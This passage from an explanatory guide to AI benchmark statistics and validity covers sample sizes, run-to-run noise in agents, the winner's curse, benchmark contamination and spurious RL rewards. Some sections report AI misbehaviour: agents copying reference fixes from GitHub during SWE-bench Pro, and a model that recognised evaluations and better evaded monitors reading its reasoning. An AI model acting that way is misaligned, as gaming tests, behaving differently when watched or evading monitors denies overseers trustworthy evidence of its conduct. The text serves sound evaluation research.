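In a similar example, Miller calculates that a three-point difference requires 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. He mistakenly uses a paired variance of 1/9. The variances and correlation he assumes give 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough. But he also assumes in this example that the answers involve no chance, and an agent's answers usually do, so 1,000 may still be too few.

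### More tasks or more attempts

The team's contract specifies 400 new tasks with five attempts each. The attempts reduce the prediction noise but leave the data noise alone. In Miller's formula, the standard error for *n* tasks and *K* attempts by each agent is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/K}{n}}$$

Here ω² is the variance from the choice of tasks, and σ² is each agent's prediction noise. Suppose that about two-thirds of the team's variance of 0.2364 is prediction noise, so that ω² is 0.076 and the two σ² terms add up to 0.16. With 400 tasks and one attempt at each, the smallest gain the team could detect with 80% power is 6.8 points. Five attempts at each task lower it to 4.6 points, and adding more attempts would not bring it below 3.9.

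Wang's measurements suggest that extra attempts often help more than this. He found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, especially between similar systems. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, between two training runs that began from the same model, the standard error from prediction noise was about six times that from data noise. Averaging each question's results over five successive checkpoints (saved stages of training) raised one run's lead over the other from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

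The calculation also exposes a weakness in the team's contract, which is better found before paying for 6,000 attempts. The team planned to conclude that the content of the notes hardly matters only if the upper end of an interval fell below three points. With these variances, the interval extends 3.2 points on each side, so even an observed difference of zero would not meet that condition. If the true difference is zero, the team would need about 950 tasks for an 80% chance of meeting it.

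### Tasks that come in groups

These formulas assume that each task is an independent draw. Many benchmarks violate that assumption because they contain several questions about one passage, or one question translated into several languages. If a model misinterprets a passage, it may get every question about it wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation between related questions. On DROP, which has several questions for each of 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed.

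The memory team's tasks may also come in groups, because several bugs can belong to the same project. When groups are of equal size, grouping multiplies the variance by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of tasks per group and ρ is the correlation between the differences within a group. If the 200 tasks came from 20 projects with ten bugs each, and ρ were only 0.1, the factor would be 1.9. The 200 tasks would then be worth about 105 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between −3.3 and 15.3 points. The claim would strictly be about new projects as well as new bugs, so the team should pick tasks from as many projects as it can.

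Attempts at the same task also form a group, so the team's contract calls for averaging them before any comparison. Overly narrow error bars seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Published gains, run again

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) checked how many reported gains in mathematical reasoning would remain after repeated runs. Many of the gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates solutions and is rewarded for the successful ones.

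They first ran nine models 20 times each and changed only the random seed, the number that starts off a computer's random choices. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and by up to 13 points on the 40 problems of AMC'23. This isn't surprising on such short tests, since one more correct answer on AIME'24 adds 3.3 points. Moving the same model to a different computer cluster could change the average by up to eight points.

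Next they retested published models on the same hardware and software, with settings tuned for each model. They averaged ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. All the trained models in this table started from the same small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Average score (%) | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Verdict on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
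| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 | 52.4 | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 | 53.2 | Not significant |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 | 53.9 | Not significant |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 86.6 | 54.9 | Modest |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 | 56.5 | Modest |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 | 55.5 | Robust |

The Open-RS models' reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks almost entirely disappeared. Light-R1, which started from a larger model, also showed no significant gain.

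Other results held up. Reinforcement learning clearly improved base models, which have learned only to predict text. One such method, Oat-Zero, raised a small mathematics model's score on MATH500 from 51.7% to 73.5%, although its developer's instruction-trained version scored 74.7%. Open Reasoner Zero beat the corresponding instruction-trained model on five of six benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, did best. OpenThinker, trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, against 12.3% and 7.3% for an ordinary instruction-trained model.

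The paper's verdicts are more clear-cut than its scores justify. FastCuRL matches or beats DeepScaleR on MATH500, OlympiadBench and AMC'23, so the difference between "modest" and "robust" rests largely on the 30 problems of AIME'25. STILL-3's six-point gain on AIME'24 is larger than prediction noise alone would usually produce. The standard deviations between single runs were 4.8 and 5.5 points, so the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points. A chart in the paper compares such averages with the spread of single runs, which is too strict a test for an average. A better reason to doubt the gain is that STILL-3 improved by only 1.7 points on AIME'25. The paper's main warning still holds, because luck in a single run of 30 problems could have produced most of these gains.

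### The same test for agents

Agents make many more random choices than a model that answers one question, and their benchmarks cost more to repeat. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported that its coding agent's score varied little across six runs, from 17.3% to 18.7% of tasks solved. But the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once in those runs, so the results on many individual tasks must have changed from run to run.

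Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a much larger study, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models in two harnesses, each at two temperatures, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. One combination averaged 23.9% but scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent would differ by two points or more about a third of the time. Many papers report improvements of about two points.

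Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In theory the model then always picks its most likely token, but rounding and the way servers group requests can change which token that is, and one different token can alter everything after it. Two runs of a Qwen model at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a defect in Django, a web framework. One then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

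Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same harness. Miller advises against using temperature to reduce noise for this reason, and because it can turn prediction noise into data noise. Repeated attempts reduce prediction noise but not data noise.

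Repeated runs can show how dependable an agent is as well as how good it is on average. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving a task on one attempt, averaged over the tasks. The chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed was 52.9%, and the chance that all five would was 15.5%. A developer who can check five patches and keep the best will care more about the 52.9% figure, while a company that lets the agent work alone will care more about the 15.5%. Results varied more extremely in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, where the same model scored anywhere from 0.000 to 0.679 (out of 1) on one task from identical starting conditions.

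Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a team needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement with 80% power, and 36 runs to detect a one-point improvement. These calculations account only for prediction noise on a fixed set of tasks. Nine runs could establish that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but a team claiming that it is better on other tasks also has to account for data noise.

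Better tools for these calculations have since appeared. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), shows how to estimate the separate sources of variation. The software library *evalci* (2026) computes paired comparisons, clustered standard errors and statistical power. The cost of the runs is the harder problem.

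### Training more than once

Training a model several times with different seeds shows how much its score depends on chance in training, which repeated runs of one finished model cannot show. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe how they spent weeks comparing data and methods for training models to reason in Greek before they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or method they had measured.

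With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between training runs, they calculate that they would need about 11 runs of each method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power. Detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40 runs of each. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. The model with that score left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Either way, a single training run of each method could have made a useless change look valuable.

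The same limit applies to Hochlehnert and colleagues' results. They tested one released model for most methods, so they can show that DeepScaleR is better than the model it started from, but someone would have to repeat the training to show that its training method reliably produces such a gain. The memory team does not need to repeat any training because its module does not retrain the model.

### The best of several versions

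Suppose the team tried ten versions of its module, none of which had any effect, and ran each on the same 200 tasks. Chance would still spread out the scores. If the standard error of the difference between any two versions is 3.4 points, each version's own share of the noise has a standard deviation of about 3.4/√2 ≈ 2.4 points. The best of ten such scores lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

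$$1.54 \times 2.4 \approx 3.7 \text{ points}$$

A team that reports only its best version should expect to announce a gain of nearly four points by chance alone. With 20 versions, the expected gain is about 4.5 points.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to overestimate the item's value. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested automatic methods for tuning language-model systems and found that the winning version's own score was consistently too favourable. The effect extends to leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that, among models with the same true ability, scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low.

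The simplest remedy is to choose the version on one set of tasks and measure its gain on another, as the memory team's contract requires. When no new tasks are available, a correction for multiple comparisons helps limit false discoveries. Holm's method, which *evalci* applies to every pairwise comparison, sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With ten comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. This doesn't correct the chosen version's measured gain, which will still tend to be too large.

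If the team's original six-point gain came from the best of several versions, the real gain is probably smaller, and detecting it would take more tasks. With one attempt per task, detecting a four-point gain would take about 1,170 tasks, more than twice the 515 needed for six points.

### Reliability depends on the claim

The choice of harness can change the order of closely matched models, but error bars for a comparison of two agents in one harness do not include this variation. Generalizability theory treats tasks and harnesses as samples from larger groups and estimates in one calculation how much each contributes to the variation in scores. Cronbach and other psychologists developed it for educational and psychological tests.

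Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply it to agent leaderboards. For a ranking of models, based on $n_t$ tasks and $n_h$ harnesses, the reliability is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_h} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_t n_h}}$$

The numerator $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. The model-by-task variance $\sigma_{MT}^2$ and the model-by-harness variance $\sigma_{MH}^2$ reflect tasks and harnesses that suit some models better than others. All other variance goes into $\sigma_e^2$, except for the general difficulty of a task, which is left out because a task that is equally hard for all models does not change their ranking. A reliability of 1 would mean that the observed scores perfectly reflect the lasting differences between models.

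Take variances of 1 for models, 1 for model-by-task, 0.5 for model-by-harness and 3.29 for the rest. The last value is π²/3, the standard allowance for chance in a yes-or-no result on the log-odds scale that Hardy and colleagues use. With 100 tasks and one harness,

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.0329} \approx 0.65$$

Infinitely many tasks would remove the second and fourth terms of the denominator, but would raise reliability only to 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67. Running the original 100 tasks in four harnesses raises reliability to 0.87.

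The same data can be much more reliable for a different claim. If a buyer wants to rank complete systems, differences between harnesses are part of what the buyer wants to measure, so they move into the numerator. Suppose that harnesses also have a variance of 0.5 of their own and that the task-by-harness variance is 1. The reliability of a ranking of systems on 100 tasks is then

$$\frac{1 + 0.5 + 0.5}{2 + (1 + 1 + 3.29)/100} \approx 0.97$$

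Hardy and colleagues analyzed 29,923 attempts at nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models (counting different reasoning settings as separate models) and 13 harnesses. Rankings of fixed systems had a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, but rankings of the underlying models had a reliability of only 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

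They also introduce inter-harness reliability, which measures how closely two randomly chosen harnesses agree when they rank models on the same tasks. It ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers.

The estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appeared on only one benchmark. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web's harness agreement runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The results also depend on which models are included, as the earlier ratios of harness to model variance did, because models of similar ability make $\sigma_M^2$ small and lower the reliability. The broad finding does not depend on any one estimate, since even the least reliable ranking of systems was more reliable than the most reliable ranking of models.

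Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks helps when the goal is a general ranking of models. Hardy and colleagues project that using all nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same number of tasks, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 and cost $8,144, whereas the full set of tests costs more than $47,000.

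The memory team uses the same model in both runs, and its contract limits the claimed gain to its own harness, so differences between harnesses add no error to that claim. If the team wanted to sell the module to people who use other harnesses, it would have to add the module to several of them and compare the gains, because even thousands of tasks in its own harness would give it little information about how the gain varies across harnesses.

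### Reliable scores for the wrong thing

Hardy and colleagues point out that a benchmark can be reliable but invalid, and their formula shows how. The term $\sigma_M^2$ includes every lasting difference between models, whatever its cause. Suppose that a model judge prefers long answers, and that the models' habits of writing at length add a variance of 1 that has nothing to do with their ability. The lasting variance then doubles to 2. With 100 tasks and one harness, reliability *rises*:

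$$R = \frac{2}{2 + 0.5429} \approx 0.79$$

But ability now accounts for only 1/2.5429 ≈ 0.39 of the variation in scores, compared with 0.65 before. The ranking has become easier to reproduce, but it is weaker evidence of which model is better.

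## Whether a gain carries over to new tasks and real work

A gain can survive any number of reruns and still be confined to the benchmark. Suppose the hypothetical memory team confirms its six points on the original 200 tasks beyond doubt, but the model had met the solutions to some of those tasks in training. If *c* is the share of leaked tasks, the measured gain is

$$G = c\,g_{\text{leaked}} + (1-c)\,g_{\text{new}}$$

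With 30% of tasks leaked, a gain of 20 points on those tasks and none on the others raises the overall score by exactly six points. Both versions of the agent use the same model, so memorised solutions that help them equally cannot produce a gain. But the module's notes might repeat an error message that prompts the model to reproduce the published fix. A customer's private code has no published fix, so the module would add nothing there.

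A gain can also fail to carry over because the team trained or tuned its system for the benchmark's format, or because the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark.

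The company audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the other 362 tasks, because the audit covered only tasks that the model often failed.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the report left out. One report describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but the original programmer had fixed three at once and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

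An agent can still pass such tests if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required an `edit_only` parameter, which the report did not explicitly request. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Contamination and overly strict tests therefore make each other worse, because a model that has seen the answer has an advantage when tests require details that nobody could work out from the report.

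To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the details of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

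These examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't establish how many, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much memory raised any score. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it is plausible, though the evidence is better at showing that exposure raises scores than by how much. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory.

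Later audits suggest that the benchmark's grading rejects some correct solutions and accepts some wrong ones. In Aggarwal and Hu's *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), two model judges looked for tests that demand unstated details and flagged 23% of the 500 tasks. The 30 best public submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest. When a model loosened the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 rejected solutions passed, enough to raise a submission's score by up to 12 points. Some of those solutions may be wrong, since 29% of rejected solutions also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. *TestJack* (2026) audited passing attempts and rejected 7.6% of them, which lowered the overall pass rate from 80.5% to 74.4%.

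### SWE-bench Pro and its repairs

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which are longer and come from projects in several programming languages. One day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common fault was tests that checked too little. One task is to allow registration without an email address, but its tests always supply one. In another, the tests require a wrong result because they come from a version of the project that still had the bug.

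OpenAI then audited the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers, in a separate review, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises this as about 30%. The engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so their count leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed. OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

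Some agents had also looked up the answers during the test, either on the internet or in the project's stored history. This differs from contamination, in which the solution is in the model's training data. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those 351 still passed. When a separate repair project blocked such sites, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes, so ordinary variation between runs cannot explain the drop.

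The new version blocks internet access while the agent works and grades the agent's changes in a clean copy of the project. Its makers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. That 66% is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files. Revised instructions were kept only if a second engineer, who had not seen the original solution, solved the task from the new text.

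The best system now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. The repairs and the blocked network rule out many shortcuts, but the public projects and their fixes are older than the models, so the models may have memorised them during training. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* acknowledges that its precautions cannot undo such memorisation.

### Random rewards and better mathematics scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) raised the same doubt about training methods. Reinforcement learning for mathematics normally rewards a model for correct answers. The study replaced these rewards with worse ones and measured the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

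| What training rewarded | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they raised the model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. If random rewards are treated as a sham treatment, correct rewards added only 7.7 points beyond it. A researcher who tested a new reward only on this model could have reported a 20-point gain from a method that taught it nothing. Random rewards had little effect on most Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

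Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened the model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained such code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training on poor rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, the score could have risen by at most 11.5 points, to 60.9%, even with code in every answer. The actual gain was larger, so training must also have made one or both kinds of answer more accurate.

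Their explanation for how random rewards could strengthen anything is that the training algorithm limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, typically by a fifth of its current value. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches that limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never restricts it. Over many random updates, tokens that were already likely would tend to become more likely.

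### Contamination, or something else?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept this account of the algorithm but think the algorithm mainly strengthened memorised answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6% without seeing the full question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any of the problems published after the Qwen model's release.

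They then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained the Qwen model on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers ruined the model's performance. They conclude that contamination caused the earlier gains.

The evidence that the model had seen MATH-500 is very strong, but the evidence that this caused the gains is weaker, because the new problems also differ from the old ones in other ways. They are long calculations with awkward decimals, whereas MATH-500 covers algebra, geometry and other subjects. The correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers, which the random one did not. A fairer comparison would use new problems of the same kinds as MATH-500. The closest evidence comes from Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, a competition held after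 the models' training data ended. Rewards other than correct answers changed the AIME 2025 score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, whereas random rewards had added 10.2 points on AIME 2024.

Part of the gain also comes from how the questions were formatted. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did considerably worse when questions came in the standard chat format, which it had never learned. Much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to the score it could already get without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several papers of this type, arguing that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model with a good prompt.

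Two later studies found gains that contamination does not easily explain. In one, *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, and calculate that the algorithm's limit has too small an effect to teach a model anything. They argue that stronger models benefit more because fewer of their answers are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

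Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetic problems, which cannot have leaked. They also tested whether answer quality explains the gains. They trained two versions of one OLMo model, saved at different stages of its original training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. In one set of 16 runs, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the starting model.

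Another experiment replaced every question with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A typical run gained far less than the best one. In one condition of the experiment with stored answers, the later version reached 80% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average. The largest gains are too big to be measurement noise, so random rewards can sometimes bring out a skill that a model already has, but they don't do so reliably.

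*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and settings. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500, but it cannot explain every gain from random rewards. Whether or not contamination is the cause, a team with a new training method should compare it with random rewards, use problems newer than the model, and repeat the experiment on other model families.

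### Ways to test for carry-over

Testing on newly written problems is the most direct way to check whether a gain carries over. If a new model leads an old one by ten points on public problems and by four on problems written last month, leakage of the public problems into its training data could account for the other six. But the gap could also shrink because the new problems are too easy or too hard to separate the two models. If an older model, trained before either set appeared, scores about the same on both, they are probably similar in difficulty. New problems can also leak once they are published, and they can't be used to detect training for a format they share with the public ones.

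Rewritten items are cheaper. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, define the problem as the difference between the score on the benchmark and the score the same model would get without contamination:

$$\Delta = s_B - s_0$$

Nobody can observe $s_0$, so Song and colleagues look for an indirect sign of contamination. In the clean condition, one copy of a model passes on a question as fully as it can and another copy answers. In the noisy condition, one or more copies each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant text before the last copy answers. They argue that an uncontaminated model should not do consistently better in the noisy condition than in the clean one. In many cases the models they tested did, which they interpret as scattered clues reviving the model's memory of the question.

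Some of this has a simpler explanation, which is that when several copies rewrite the question, the answering model gets several versions of it, produced with more computing, while in the clean condition it gets only one. A better control would have several copies rewrite the question faithfully. The test also used only 100 questions, so small differences mean little. More generally, rewriting can make a question harder or easier, and a model that has learned the underlying solution may recognise it in any wording.

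OpenAI recommends private test sets, which are never published, and points to GDPval, whose tasks professionals wrote in private and trained reviewers grade. Such sets are expensive, and outsiders cannot check them for faults the way the LessWrong author checked SWE-bench Pro. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, so the set is not fully private. A team that repeatedly tests new versions on the same private set will also gradually select versions that do well on that particular set, even without seeing the questions.

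The remaining method is to give every model the same preparation, such as a short period of training on the test's format, before comparing them. This removes the head start of a model whose developer had already done so. The chat format in Wu and colleagues' study shows how large that head start can be. But the test then measures what the models can readily learn instead of what they can already do. In Mao and colleagues' study, two OLMo versions both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic, but after the same training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. A company that plans to train a model further needs the scores from after training, while a buyer who will use it as it comes needs the scores from before.

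The memory team's contract requires 400 tasks that the team has never run, but the model may still have seen them. The team should choose bugs that programmers fixed after the model's training data ended, and block internet access while the agent works.

### Validity for one system at a time

The difference between Qwen and Llama on MATH-500 suggests that the benchmark may be valid for some models and not others. A high score is poor evidence of mathematical ability in a model that can recite half the problems, but the same questions may work well for a model that cannot. *Measuring the Ruler*, Schmon's paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes more generally that validity belongs to a benchmark and a system together. Evidence that a benchmark measured reasoning in one model does not automatically apply to a model with a different training history.

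Schmon applies this to saturation, the point at which most leading models score near the maximum. Schmon treats saturation as evidence about whether the scores still mean what they once did, whereas the usual response is to write a harder test. The examples come from GSM8K and two other well-known benchmarks. Schmon also proposes that benchmark papers include a short Validity Transfer Report stating their assumptions.

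The argument fits the history of SWE-bench Verified. The 500 tasks stayed the same while newer models had more opportunity to learn their solutions, so evidence from 2024 that the scores reflected programming skill became less relevant to models from 2026. Applied strictly, however, the argument means that a leaderboard comparing 50 models would need separate evidence for each model, and much of that evidence concerns training data that companies keep secret. Saturation is also ambiguous, because models can reach the top of a benchmark by memorising it or by becoming good at the work, and telling these apart requires one of the tests for carry-over.

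### Whether benchmarks of one ability agree

Another approach is to check many benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity, meaning that scores should agree more closely between tests of the same ability than between tests of different abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, tests for both with a method called the structured capabilities model.

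Kearns used the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from logic puzzles to spotting sarcasm. Nearly everything correlated with everything else (0.64 on average), partly because bigger models do better at most things. Psychologists' usual methods ignore size, since people have no equivalent of it, and may mistake it for general intelligence. The structured model therefore includes it:

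$$f_j = w \log n_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad x_j = L f_j + e_j$$

Model *j* has $n_j$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Its abilities $f_j$ depend partly on its size and partly on other factors, $\varepsilon_j$. Its scores $x_j$ depend on those abilities, with weights *L*, and on errors specific to each set of questions, $e_j$. Kearns first rescales the scores to account for lucky guesses and for scores leveling off near the top and bottom.

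An ordinary analysis found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation. The structured model found three substantial factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. One covers simple counting and parsing, another reasoning and the meaning of a text, and the last tracking a situation over several steps. Kearns concludes that the single "general ability" in earlier studies mostly reflected model size.

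His own results suggest that rescaling the scores, rather than including model size, broke up the dominant factor. When he ran the analysis with rescaled scores but without model size, he found nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%.

The structured model also predicted scores on a set of questions left out of the analysis. Its average error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the main alternative, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of the difference came from one of the 19 sets. Many models on such leaderboards are also close variants of one another, so there is less independent evidence than the count of 4,395 suggests. An earlier study of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove near-duplicates.

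The thesis covers only multiple-choice questions from one collection, and Kearns does not claim that the abilities cause the scores. Benchmarks could also agree because the same models had seen leaked questions from all of them. The idea is still useful for judging a gain, because a method that improves mathematical ability should raise scores on several mathematics benchmarks, as correct rewards did. Random rewards added 21.4 points on MATH-500 but little on AIME 2025, as we would expect if the gain were confined to one test.

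### When a model recognises the test

OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters most for tests of conduct. If a model leaves a confidential file alone because it suspects a test, it may not do the same in an office where nobody seems to be watching. Recognition threatens coding scores less, because a correct bug fix is correct whatever the model believed while writing it, although a model could try harder in a test or tailor its work to the grader. Signs of recognition don't prove that behaviour changed, but testers can check by comparing what the model does in an obviously artificial version of a task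 and in a version built from real files and messages.

### Real work

Even a clean benchmark may leave out much of a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task. In research tasks, they tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. A test with one correct answer may never expose these weaknesses.

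The tasks and standards come from one employer, so the 17-point difference may not hold elsewhere. But the index would not have shown this difference to an employer with similar work.

Epoch graded what the models produced, but a randomised trial can test whether they make people more productive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed they had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Models at the time already did well on coding benchmarks, but those benchmarks did not measure the time a programmer spends writing prompts, waiting and correcting the result.

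Those tools are now out of date. METR began a larger trial with newer ones later in 2025, and in February 2026 it estimated that AI instead saved time, about 18% for programmers from the original study and about 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

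The memory team could run a similar trial more easily, because it is comparing two versions of an agent, so nobody has to give up AI. For a few months, software could randomly assign each incoming bug report to the agent with or without the module. The team would record how many fixes the maintainers accept, how long review takes, and how many bugs come back. If the software assigns each report before any engineer reads it, nobody can keep the most suitable bugs for the version they prefer.

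## Claims about processes inside the model

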